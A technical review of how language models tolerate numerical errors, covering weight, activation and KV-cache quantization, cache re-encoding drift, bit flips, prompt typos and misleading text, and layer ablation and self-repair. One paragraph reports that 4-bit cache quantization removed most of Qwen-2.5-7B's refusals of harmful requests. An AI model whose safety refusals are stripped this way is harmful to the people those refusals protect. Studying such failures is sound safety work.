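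If a group contains the numbers −0.80, −0.23, 0.14 and 0.70, 4-bit storage divides their range of 1.5 into 15 steps of 0.1. The model stores the numbers as the integers 0, 6, 9 and 15 and reads them back as −0.80, −0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, so none is off by more than 0.04. If the last number is 14.20 instead, the step grows to 1.0, the integers become 0, 1, 1 and 15, and the model reads back −0.80, 0.20, 0.20 and 14.20. The outlier is unchanged, but the second number has changed sign and is now the same as the third.

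*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of remedies for this problem, argues that the error depends on the ratio of the most extreme number in a group to the typical one. *Lynx* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the cache, in which the number of useful levels in a b-bit format is about 2^b times the ratio of the ordinary magnitude to the outlier's. In its example, an outlier leaves an 8-bit format with about three useful levels, or roughly 1.5 bits. By that rule, the outlier would be about 85 times larger than the ordinary numbers.

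A common remedy for outliers is to rotate a vector before rounding it and undo the rotation afterwards. A suitable rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but no outlier.

Rounding weights to four bits differs somewhat from rounding cached numbers to four bits, however. The weights are fixed, so a method can take hours to round them before anyone uses the model. GPTQ, for example, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error. The cache is created during a request, so the software has to round it immediately. Results at equal bit widths therefore compare what current methods achieve for weights and for the cache.

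### Weights and cache in the same reasoning models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*. They tested seven reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Six learned this from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the seventh, QwQ-32B, learned it through reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over three maths tests, a science test and a programming test, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens.

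The table gives the change in percentage points from the BF16 score, using the best method for each setting.

| Model | BF16 score | Weights, 4 bits | Cache, 4 bits | Weights, 3 bits | Cache, 3 bits | All three, 8 bits | All three, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 48.7 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −10.7 | −11.0 | +1.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen-7B | 63.3 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −4.5 | −5.0 | +0.9 | −10.4 |
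| Llama-8B | 59.7 | −1.6 | +0.4 | −13.4 | −4.0 | +0.8 | −5.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 71.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −2.8 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −4.5 |
| Qwen-32B | 74.5 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | −0.1 | +1.6 | −2.2 | −4.4 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama-70B | 74.1 | −2.6 | −0.6 | −7.2 | −2.9 | +0.4 | −3.4 |

Rounding should not make a model better at maths, so QwQ's gain of 1.6 points is probably chance, and differences of that size mean little. Choosing the best of two or three methods also makes every setting look slightly better than it is. Even so, six of the seven models lost less from a 4-bit cache than from 4-bit weights. At 3 bits, the two Llama models lost much more from the weights, but QwQ and the two smallest Qwen models lost slightly more from the cache.

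The rounding method can matter far more than whether it is applied to weights, activations or cache. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-7B scored 61.6 with one method and 6.3 with another. Liu and colleagues trace the failure to a constant that this model and Qwen-1.5B add to their keys and values, which creates huge outliers. The better method rounds the keys before the model adds the constant.

A failure of this kind might also explain why Qwen-2.5-7B stopped refusing most harmful requests when *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested it with a 4-bit cache. Between 91 and 100 per cent of the refusals it gave with an intact cache disappeared, compared with 1.5 to 15.2 per cent in Mistral-7B. The paper attributes the difference to the layers involved, since Qwen's refusals depend on its first layer and Mistral's depend on twelve. But Qwen-2.5-7B is closely related to the model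 that scored 6.3, so it may have lost the ability to write coherent text, including refusals.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more fragile than learning from another model's answers, but their results give this limited support. When weights were rounded to 3 bits with the AWQ method, QwQ-32B lost 5.2 points and Qwen-32B lost 3.2, but with GPTQ, QwQ lost 2.2 and Qwen lost 4.8. Only the 3-bit cache hurt QwQ more with both methods.

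Difficulty has a more consistent effect, with larger losses on harder problems. With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, Qwen-32B lost 4.2 points on competition maths, 1.4 on a mixed set of maths problems and nothing on primary-school arithmetic. Longer chains of thought give rounding more chances to change a close choice, but hard problems also leave less room for small mistakes. Severe rounding can also lengthen the chains. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found longer reasoning and lower accuracy in five quantized models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but Liu and colleagues saw longer answers only with severe rounding, such as 3-bit weights, and mostly in small models.

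### Activations are harder to round

In most of the seven models, rounding everything to 4 bits caused a clearly larger loss than the separate losses from rounding weights and cache added together. In Qwen-14B, the separate losses add up to 1.7 points, while rounding everything lost 4.5. Most of the difference probably comes from the activations, though the tests that rounded everything also rounded the weights in larger groups. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), which tested another family of 4-bit and 8-bit formats, compared models with 4-bit weights and either 16-bit or 8-bit activations and found that most of the damage came from the weights. So activations cause little trouble at 8 bits and become a problem somewhere below that.

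Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded only the activations. They rotated the input of every linear layer (a layer that multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights), then rounded it to 4 bits. In Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 per cent. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model answers general-knowledge questions from memory, fell by 10 to 17 per cent of its original value. Accuracy on questions about a short passage in the prompt fell by at most 6 per cent.

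The lost answers were mostly obscure facts. Rounding removed an answer six to eight times as often when none of the other full-precision models could give it as when all of them could. Such losses barely change perplexity because ordinary text consists mostly of common words and phrases. A fault that leaves perplexity almost unchanged, like the cache errors in the embedded DRAM experiment, could therefore still remove knowledge that someone needs.

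Without the rotation, 4-bit activations made these models unusable, because the step between levels was so large that most numbers were rounded to zero. In an experiment on single layers, this rounding to zero damaged the retrieval of information from the prompt much more than random noise of the same size. With the rotation, noise could do more harm than rounding. In Llama-3.2-3B, noise of the same size as the rounding error gave the same perplexity but reduced TriviaQA accuracy by 3.1 times as much.

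These activation errors also reach the cache. The layers that compute keys and values receive rounded inputs, so the cached keys and values are slightly wrong even when stored at full precision.

Weight rounding seems to affect different tasks from activation rounding. In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) looked for the best use of a fixed amount of memory in Qwen3 models. For science questions, 4-bit weights were usually the best choice. But in competition maths, an 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights consistently beat a 14-billion-parameter one with 4-bit weights, although the two take up about the same space. Kim and colleagues suggest that calculation depends on precise weights and knowledge depends on the number of weights. A larger model stores more knowledge before rounding, so this result doesn't contradict the loss of facts under activation rounding.

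### Two bits and long texts

Going from 4 bits to 2 makes the step between representable values five times larger. *Kitty* (2025) tested both precisions on the cache with KIVI, a widely used method from 2024. The average scores of Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B barely fell at 4 bits, but dropped by 15.2 and 10.2 points at 2 bits. *D-Quant* (2026) avoided nearly all of this loss at 2.26 bits per number by using a variable-length code, which gives common values shorter codes than rare ones. It measured accuracy on RULER, a test of finding and using information in texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

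*KVTuner* (2025) reports results for a milder case, an 8-bit cache with everything else unchanged. The next table lists these results with those for activations. The scores come from different tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| What is rounded | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache, 8 bits | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Cache, 4 bits | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 59.1 or 57.3, depending on the method |
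| Cache, 2.26 bits | Llama-3.1-8B | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Cache, 2.26 bits | Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Cache, 2 bits (KIVI) | Qwen3-8B | – | 15.2 points lower |
| Cache, 2 bits (KIVI) | LLaMA3-8B | – | 10.2 points lower |
| Activations, 4 bits | Three models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters | – | 10 to 17 per cent fewer TriviaQA answers |

In the microscaling benchmark, some methods lost accuracy when the cache was reduced to 8 bits, while others stayed stable.

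*Few Bits, One Law* (2026) shows that a model's performance with 2-bit weights depends heavily on the rest of the system. With 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations, LLaMA3-1B had a perplexity of 35.2 with evenly spaced activation levels and 13.8 with the paper's own scheme.

Cache rounding does more harm in longer texts with some methods but not others. D-Quant stayed close to the unquantized scores up to 128,000 tokens, but the other methods in its comparison fell further behind it as the texts grew longer. The refusal results for Mistral-7B showed no steady trend when the researchers added up to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text. Cache rounding also saves the most memory in long texts, because the cache can take up more memory than the weights. According to Kim and colleagues, Qwen3-4B takes up 2.49 GB with 4-bit weights, while its full-precision cache for a 32,000-token answer takes up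 4.42 GB.

### Why keys and values round differently

According to *KVarN* (2026), KIVI groups keys by channel and values by token because the two have different statistics. A channel is one position in the vector, such as the 57th number of every key. In many models, a few key channels hold large numbers for every token, while values have no such pattern.

Suppose three tokens have these keys:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
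|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.3 | −0.2 | 20 |
| Token B | −0.1 | 0.4 | 21 |
| Token C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 19 |

If each token forms a group, the 4-bit step is about 1.3, which is too coarse to preserve the differences in the first two channels. If each channel forms a group, the steps are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.13, which are small enough to keep those differences. Grouping by token also uses most of its precision on the large channel's value, which hardly affects attention because the softmax cancels the part that all three keys share.

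For years, researchers took such results to mean that keys need more bits than values. In *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache*, Gupta and Li (2026) tested whether the results were due to the grouping. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. Gupta and Li rounded only the draft model's cache and measured how many proposals the larger model accepted, across six pairs of models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters.

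With groups formed by token, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values gave an acceptance rate 10.9 points higher than 4-bit keys and 8-bit values. With keys grouped by channel, the difference was −0.25 points. Other details of the set-up also differed between these comparisons, so a repeat test on one pair of Qwen2.5 models changed only how the keys were rounded. The advantage of extra key bits fell from 28.7 points to −0.3.

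Keys still needed more precision than values in a harder test, where the Qwen2.5 draft model had to find a passkey in a text of about 16,000 tokens. The model scored higher with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values than with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values, by 81 points with the first grouping and 16 with the second. *VecInfer* (2025) also found keys more sensitive than values after suppressing the keys' outliers. A measurement in *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) suggests one reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of an error varied widely between key channels and much less between value channels, with relative spreads of 0.84 and 0.18. A method that treats all channels alike will therefore sometimes put a large error in a highly sensitive channel.

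Noise experiments have a similar difficulty. Gupta and Li added random noise to the cache of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent of the typical size of the numbers in each layer. The model's first choice of token stayed the same 99.2 per cent of the time with noise in the values, but only 61.7 per cent with noise in the keys. However, outlier channels inflate the typical size of the keys, so 3 per cent noise may have disturbed the values mildly and most key channels severely.

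### Do errors build up when the cache is rounded again?

Servers sometimes decode cached numbers and encode them again, for instance when they rearrange the requests in a batch. Huang and Wu (2026), in *Testing Quantized KV-Cache Maintenance*, measured how far the numbers drift as a result, using Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B on 16 maths questions.

Each cycle in the test encoded the cache twice and should have changed nothing. In the control, the cache kept its shape. In the other version, the software duplicated the batch, encoded it, selected the original half and encoded that again. The table shows the median drift from the first encoded version, as a percentage of the cache's overall size.

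| Model and precision | Same shape, 1 cycle | Same shape, 16 cycles | Duplicated, 1 cycle | Duplicated, 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 bits | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.34 | 7.45 |
| Qwen3, 8 bits | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| SmolLM3, 4 bits | 0.18 | 0.23 | 2.00 | 11.82 |
| SmolLM3, 8 bits | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1.49 |

Rounding errors build up over repeated cycles, but hardly at all if the groups stay the same, because a number already on an allowed level rounds to itself, or nearly so. Duplicating the batch regrouped the numbers, which changed their scales and allowed levels. When Huang and Wu kept the original members of each group together on one question, the extra drift disappeared. The other grouping method they tested never produced this extra drift. At 4 bits, sixteen times as many cycles produced about six times as much drift, so the errors partly cancelled.

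Speculative decoding can also cause drift. The software keeps the newest tokens in a buffer at full precision and encodes them when the buffer is full. If rejected tokens have filled the buffer, deleting them doesn't restore the earlier numbers. In six tests of a repair that Huang and Wu wrote themselves, the remaining cache differed from its earlier state by 0.5 to 10.8 per cent, and the next token changed in one test. In a similar test, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, restored the cache exactly in all 18 cases.

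The effect on answers is much less clear. Among 768 observations, the drift changed the most likely next token only once. In one case, SmolLM3 used 52 working weeks where the problem said 50 and answered 59,800 instead of 57,500. This error appeared after one cycle, but after sixteen cycles the answer was correct again. Huang and Wu had decided in advance to expand the study only if they found such cases in both models. They did not find them in both, so they do not claim that repeated encoding generally worsens answers.

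### Differences that arise without any fault

Even an unquantized model makes rounding errors, and they depend on the order of the calculation. BF16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 258. GPUs usually keep more digits while they add, which makes these differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them. The order can change with the batch size, the type of processor or the number of tokens the model handles at once.

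Huang and Wu incidentally found that, in an unquantized cache, the keys and values of one new token differed by 1.7 per cent depending on whether the model processed it alone or together with another token. One duplicated cycle at 4 bits causes about as much drift, but across the whole cache rather than in one token. The 1.7 per cent difference had a negligible effect on the next token's probabilities in that case.

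Over a long answer, such differences can accumulate and change the text. Greedy speculative decoding should produce exactly what the larger model would write alone. When Gupta and Li had the larger model check several tokens at once, the text matched on only 2 to 5 prompts out of 12 or 24, even with an unquantized draft cache. It matched in a test where the model checked one token at a time. They call checking several tokens at once "not yet exact" but don't identify the cause, so a programming error is also possible.

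A fault experiment therefore has to compare runs with the same batch size, hardware and order of calculation, or at least measure how often answers change without a fault. Otherwise the batch effect that Yamamoto and Matsuura found would look like the effect of a bit flip.

The change rate also doesn't measure how large a disturbance was. When Huang and Wu let the models continue writing, re-encoding in the same shape changed 246 of 256 continuations. The duplicated version changed 245, although its drift was up to 50 times larger in some settings. A disturbance large enough to flip the closest token choices in a long answer already changes most answers, so a larger one can change few more. All the finished answers that could be compared were still correct, but most continuations reached the length limit before finishing.

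### Many small errors and one large one

If a model works with a 4-bit cache, most single bit flips in its cached values are probably harmless. For example, in a group of values that runs from −1 to 1, rounding to 4 bits moves each number by up to 0.07, and rounding to 2 bits by up to 0.33. Flipping the top mantissa bit of a cached 0.5 moves only that number, by 0.25.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu use an approximation in which damage grows with the square of each error. By that approximation, the flip does as much damage as ordinary 4-bit rounding of 42 equally sensitive numbers. Qwen3-8B's cache holds 73,728 numbers for every token.

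A flip in the top exponent bit turns the same value into 1.7 × 10^38. The approximation no longer applies, because it assumes that the network responds smoothly to small changes, and an error this large replaces the whole vector after normalisation. The other errors are too small to cancel it. Engineers also choose a rounding method after checking that the model still works with it, but nobody can check an accidental fault in advance.

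Quantized caches are vulnerable to bit flips in their scales, which, unlike the stored integers, are not confined to a small range. In Gupta and Li's format, 32 key numbers of 4 bits share a scale and a minimum, both stored in BF16. The group takes up 160 bits, two of which are the top exponent bits of the scale and the minimum. A random flip would hit a top exponent bit once in 80 times, compared with once in 16 in a BF16 cache. But flipping that bit in a scale of 0.1 could make nearly all 32 key numbers enormous at once.

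## How do errors in the prompt and in activations spread or fade?

A typo in the prompt changes far more numbers inside the model than a bit flip does, yet strong models usually still answer correctly. They are much less reliable when the prompt contains plausible text that points to a wrong answer. Errors placed directly in activations seldom fade as they pass through the layers. In the available measurements, they mostly keep their size but change direction, and the model often still answers correctly because the rest of the network carries enough of the right information.

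### Typos, spacing and layout

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant how to "rest" a password. The typo changes the cached keys and values from that point on, but the model's training text contains many such typos, and the word "password" makes the intended meaning fairly obvious.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models on six multiple-choice tests after altering the questions in ways that should not affect the correct answer. In the samples checked, 99.8 per cent of the altered questions kept all the necessary information. Errors in words and spacing did similar harm across the models. The worst alteration of this kind lowered accuracy by 6.5 per cent in Claude Opus 4.5, by 9.3 per cent in GPT-5 and by 7.1 to 9.4 per cent in Qwen3 and Llama models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A typical typo does less damage. Typos alone lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy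 by about 2 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it had little opportunity to detect a misread word.

Padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks affected the models very differently. The worst padding lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B by 21.6 per cent and Qwen3-8B by 16.5 per cent, but those of Opus 4.5 by only 1.9 per cent and GPT-5 by 0.8 per cent. Surprisingly, these meaningless characters hurt a small model more than misspelled words do. Some of the loss may come from the marking. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five ways of asking for the same answer, using four models and 140,000 outputs, and found that much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the marking program could read the answer. A correct answer in an unexpected form can therefore look like a failure to understand the question.

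Older models could be extremely sensitive to the form of a prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4 per cent with its worst prompt and about 55 per cent with its best.

The effect of typos also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) imitated real keyboard typos in 12 languages, leaving numbers unchanged. They tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen3 models' average score on reading questions fell from just over 50 to about 45, while their score on judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed. With seven typos for every ten words, their score on maths problems fell from about 40 to 27. Typos lowered the smallest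 Gemma model's score by 9.9 per cent and the largest's by 3.7 per cent.

In the same study, the models handled realistic typos better than random letter changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the realistic typos had appeared in the training data. If so, models are more robust to familiar errors as well as to small ones.

An error in the prompt can affect a model even when its answer stays correct. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text and found that frequent keyboard typos lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points. The larger models lost less accuracy, but the quality of their probabilities did not always decline less. A model that picks the right answer with less confidence may have a narrower margin over the alternatives, so a second error could more easily change its answer.

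### Irrelevant sentences and misleading ones

Much of the concern about irrelevant text goes back to GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They wrote 50 variants of each of 100 primary-school maths problems, changing the names and numbers, and all 25 models they tested scored lower on the variants. In a further test, adding one clause that seemed relevant but was not reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. They concluded that the models did not really reason.

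The first of these results now looks weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and controlled for differences in problem difficulty. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder, and controlling for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses, so their work does not affect the 65 per cent figure.

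In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested newer models on the same 100 problems with a new set of alterations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with heavily altered problems weighted more than lightly altered ones in every row but the first.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
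|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and corrupted words | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| New layout, same words | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Longer, inessential background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |

The two strongest models' scores barely change under any of these alterations. GPT-4o-mini loses about a quarter of its score when the prompt contains extra text, and Phi4-mini loses about a third when it contains corrupted words, but each loses fairly little from the other change. These alterations differ from the clauses in GSM-Symbolic, so the scores don't show how much the newer models would have lost on the original test. The problems are also easy for these models, and o4-mini solves almost all of them.

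Remembering familiar problems helps less in another of Golsefid's tests, in which some versions of the problems had an impossible premise. The right response was to point this out, but the three commercial models did so in only 7 to 8 per cent of cases and mostly calculated a number in the rest. Phi4-mini pointed it out in 47 per cent. A misspelled word usually leaves enough evidence to recover the original, but a model can correct a well-written false statement only from its own knowledge.

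Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found a similar divide between irrelevant and misleading text. They added to the prompt an unrelated document, an unrelated chat or a passage written to resemble the question. The scores are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Clean prompt | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
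| Questions that combine several documents (MuSiQue) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Questions that test for social bias (BBQ) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Retail customer service with tools (TauBench) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so each loss on it amounts to one or two problems. The drop on MuSiQue is far too large to be due to chance. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell much less on MuSiQue, from 85.0 to 64.3, but lost just as heavily on the customer service task. That task requires a model to keep track of a conversation, which may be why somebody else's chat is so harmful.

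Two of the paper's larger claims need correcting. The headline loss of up to 80 per cent is for a distilled 8-billion-parameter model and is based on the harmonic mean of 11 scores. A harmonic mean gives far more weight to the lowest score, and this model's customer-service score had fallen from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the loss is 45 per cent. Lee and colleagues also argue that random text is enough to make a model misaligned, and cite the fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the bias questions, but the misleading passages caused that fall. Unrelated documents lowered the score by 4 points.

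The models also gave a disproportionate share of their attention to tokens of the added text, especially when the answer was wrong. A faulty key can do harm by drawing attention in the same way, but here the model computed every key correctly.

### Six kinds of damage inside small models

Scores alone can't show what happens between a damaged prompt and the answer. Chan, Liu and colleagues (*How Perturbations Propagate*, 2026) followed six kinds of damage through four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, none larger than about 1.5 billion parameters. They took 300 passages of at least 128 tokens from Wikipedia text and changed a set share of each one. They replaced characters at random or with neighbouring keys, replaced tokens at random, replaced words at random or with synonyms, or shuffled the tokens within one continuous stretch.

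The table gives two measures of the output for the smallest GPT-2. Divergence is the number of edits needed to turn one output into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable a text is under the model, per token, and was 3.92 for the clean passages.

| Damage | Divergence, 5% | Divergence, 30% | Surprise, 5% | Surprise, 30% | Surprise, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
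| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

Error rates for characters and words aren't directly comparable. If each character has a 5 per cent chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23 per cent chance of containing an error. This makes character errors seem by far the worst at 5 per cent. It is fairer to compare 5 per cent of characters with close to 30 per cent of words, and then the divergence is almost the same, 0.54 against 0.57.

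In the surprise column, the value is lower when half the characters are wrong than when 30 per cent are, probably because badly damaged words break up into single characters, and there are fewer than a hundred of those to choose from. With half the tokens replaced, surprise reaches 10.24, close to the 10.8 of a model that assigns equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The measure therefore appears to include surprise at the random tokens themselves, which no model could predict. It reflects how strange the text has become at least as much as how badly the model now works.

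The divergence values of 0.11 and 0.18 are also puzzlingly low, since one changed token normally redirects the rest of a generated answer. Perhaps the outputs include the prompt, or the comparison treats each position separately, so changes don't accumulate.

Chan and colleagues compared the model's vectors for the clean and damaged passages in every layer, using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment. Similarity generally fell as the damage grew. It was lowest after random characters and typos, and stayed fairly high after shuffling. But as the researchers note, a misspelled word often splits into several tokens, which shifts all the following text to later positions, so the comparison pairs vectors from different words. Only random tokens and shuffling keep the positions aligned.

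Shuffling also has an advantage over random replacement that has little to do with word order. If a shuffled stretch covers 30 per cent of a passage and is placed at random, on average 35 per cent of the passage comes before it, which the shuffling cannot affect. Random replacement at the same rate usually changes one of the first few tokens, so it can affect almost the whole passage.

Another measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many independent directions the vectors vary in. Random characters and typos lowered it in the early layers of the smallest GPT-2, whereas random tokens raised it more than any other kind of damage. No two measures rank all six kinds of damage in the same order.

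Chan and colleagues then examined that model's 144 attention heads. Some heads attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current phrase. When 30 per cent of the text was damaged, these heads tended to spread their attention more widely, with a correlation of between 0.27 and 0.61 depending on the type of damage. This makes sense, because a damaged phrase no longer matches its earlier copy. For heads that attend to the previous token, the correlation was negative when the text was shuffled (−0.67).

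The researchers also used activation patching, in which they ran the model on damaged text, replaced one attention head's output with its output on the clean text, and measured how much of the score recovered. Recovery was greatest for heads that tend to copy an attended token into the output. The correlation between copying and recovery was 0.73 for text damaged with random tokens and 0.51 for shuffled text, even after controlling for the layer and for how strongly a head can affect the model. The researchers don't claim that copying causes the recovery, since these heads may be influential in general.

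The damage depended on which wrong tokens were used as well as how many. When 30 per cent of positions could be changed, tokens chosen by a search to do damage raised the smallest GPT-2's surprise to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens in the same positions. The chosen tokens raised surprise more than random ones in all six models.

Scores from models this small and old are a poor guide to current ones. In Golsefid's test, corrupted words lowered Phi4-mini's score by 25 points and didn't lower o4-mini's, so the ability to recover from a typo depends on the model. The comparison between the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families is also unreliable. With 5 per cent random tokens, GPT-2 models seemed worse, but their surprise per token was already higher on clean text, and the order reversed once Chan and colleagues subtracted this difference. The families also split text into different tokens,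 so surprise per token isn't quite the same measure for both. The facts that follow from the models' design should carry over to current ones: a typo can change the number of tokens, damage cannot reach earlier positions, and two errors with the same effect on the output may have quite different effects on the vectors that the model goes on to cache.

### Does a disturbance grow from layer to layer?

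When an error is injected into an activation, there is no misspelled word for the model to correct using the surrounding text. Any recovery has to come from the network's own calculations.

Measurements in *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) suggest that an error in activations neither grows sharply nor dies out as it passes through layers, but does change direction. In GPT-OSS, an edit made directly at layer 10 changed the vectors there by 2.5 per cent of their length. Edits made one and two layers earlier reached layer 10 with sizes of about 3.0 and 3.5 per cent. The cosine between the arriving error and the direct edit was 0.81 after one layer and 0.65 after two, or angles of roughly 36 and 49 degrees.

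The first layers of Qwen2.5 rotated the error much more. An edit made one layer earlier arrived at layer 1 with a size of 2.8 per cent and a cosine of 0.18, so it pointed in an almost unrelated direction. These were small, structured edits in two models, and a random bit flip could behave differently. Still, the results give reason to doubt that an error's size predicts its effect, because an error that ends up at right angles to everything the output depends on is harmless at any moderate size.

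According to *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, the plain distance between the vectors of two different prompts also generally increases with depth. This doesn't necessarily make the difference more important. If the vectors themselves get longer, a disturbance can grow and still be the same fraction of their length.

Whether an error grows can depend on the network's architecture. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) added noise to the hidden state of models that run the same layers repeatedly and measured its size after each pass. The noise grew in designs that carry the state forward from one pass to the next, but shrank in designs that reread the original input on every pass, because they have an undamaged copy to return to. An ordinary model's cache plays a similar role, since each layer can fetch correct keys and values for earlier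 tokens even when the current token's vector is slightly wrong. Damage to the cache partly removes this source of correction.

Noise can also leave a trace that affects later tokens. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed the tokens of one sentence in every layer, either by adding random noise to the outputs of attention and the perceptron or by setting some of the numbers in those outputs to zero and enlarging the rest. The models could recognise the disturbance when answering a two-choice question. If the question comes after the sentence, its own tokens are not disturbed, so the noise can reach the answer only through the sentence's keys and values.

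### Removing layers and attention heads

Deleting part of a network is a more drastic test, because it removes information as well as disturbing it, but the effects are surprisingly mild. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), removing the first layer did serious damage, but removing any other single layer barely raised perplexity. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy in predicting the next token, and those with more layers were more robust.

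The simplest explanation is redundancy. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so when one layer is missing, the other layers' contributions are still there. If neighbouring layers make similar small improvements, losing one of them does little damage. The first layer is different because all the later ones depend on it to turn bare tokens into something they can use. By this account, the damage is small from the start, and nothing repairs it.

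In other experiments, models do repair some of the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the predicted token. Another layer often contributed more, making up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without random deletions, so they had not learned it as a response to missing parts.

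The same paper describes late perceptrons that normally lower the logit of the most likely token. This could partly compensate for an error without any component detecting it. Suppose the attention layers add 4 to a token's logit and a late perceptron subtracts half of that, leaving a net gain of 2. If an ablation removes 2 of the 4, the perceptron subtracts only 1, so the net gain falls by 1 rather than 2.

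*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the model's training data. If a head adds 2.0 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.7, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and usually left a small, noticeable loss.

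Some repair appeared even for heads in the last layer. No attention or perceptron layer follows them in this model, so the final normalisation is the likely cause. For example, if the final vector has a component of 6 that favours the correct token and a component of 8 in an unrelated direction, its length is 10, and normalising it to a length of 1 leaves 0.60 for the correct token. Removing a head that supplied half of the 6 would leave 0.30 if the scale stayed the same. But the removal also shortens the vector to about 8.5, so normalisation leaves 0.35 instead, which can recover about a sixth of the loss.

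Normalisation has the opposite effect when an error adds something. Noise of length 10 at right angles to both components stretches the vector to 14.1, so normalisation reduces the correct token's share from 0.60 to 0.42. Normalisation therefore softens the loss of a component but shrinks everything else when an error adds a large value. It also rescales the scores of all tokens by roughly the same factor, so it cannot restore their original order. Some of the measured self-repair may therefore bring a logit closer to its original value without preserving the token that greedy decoding would choose.

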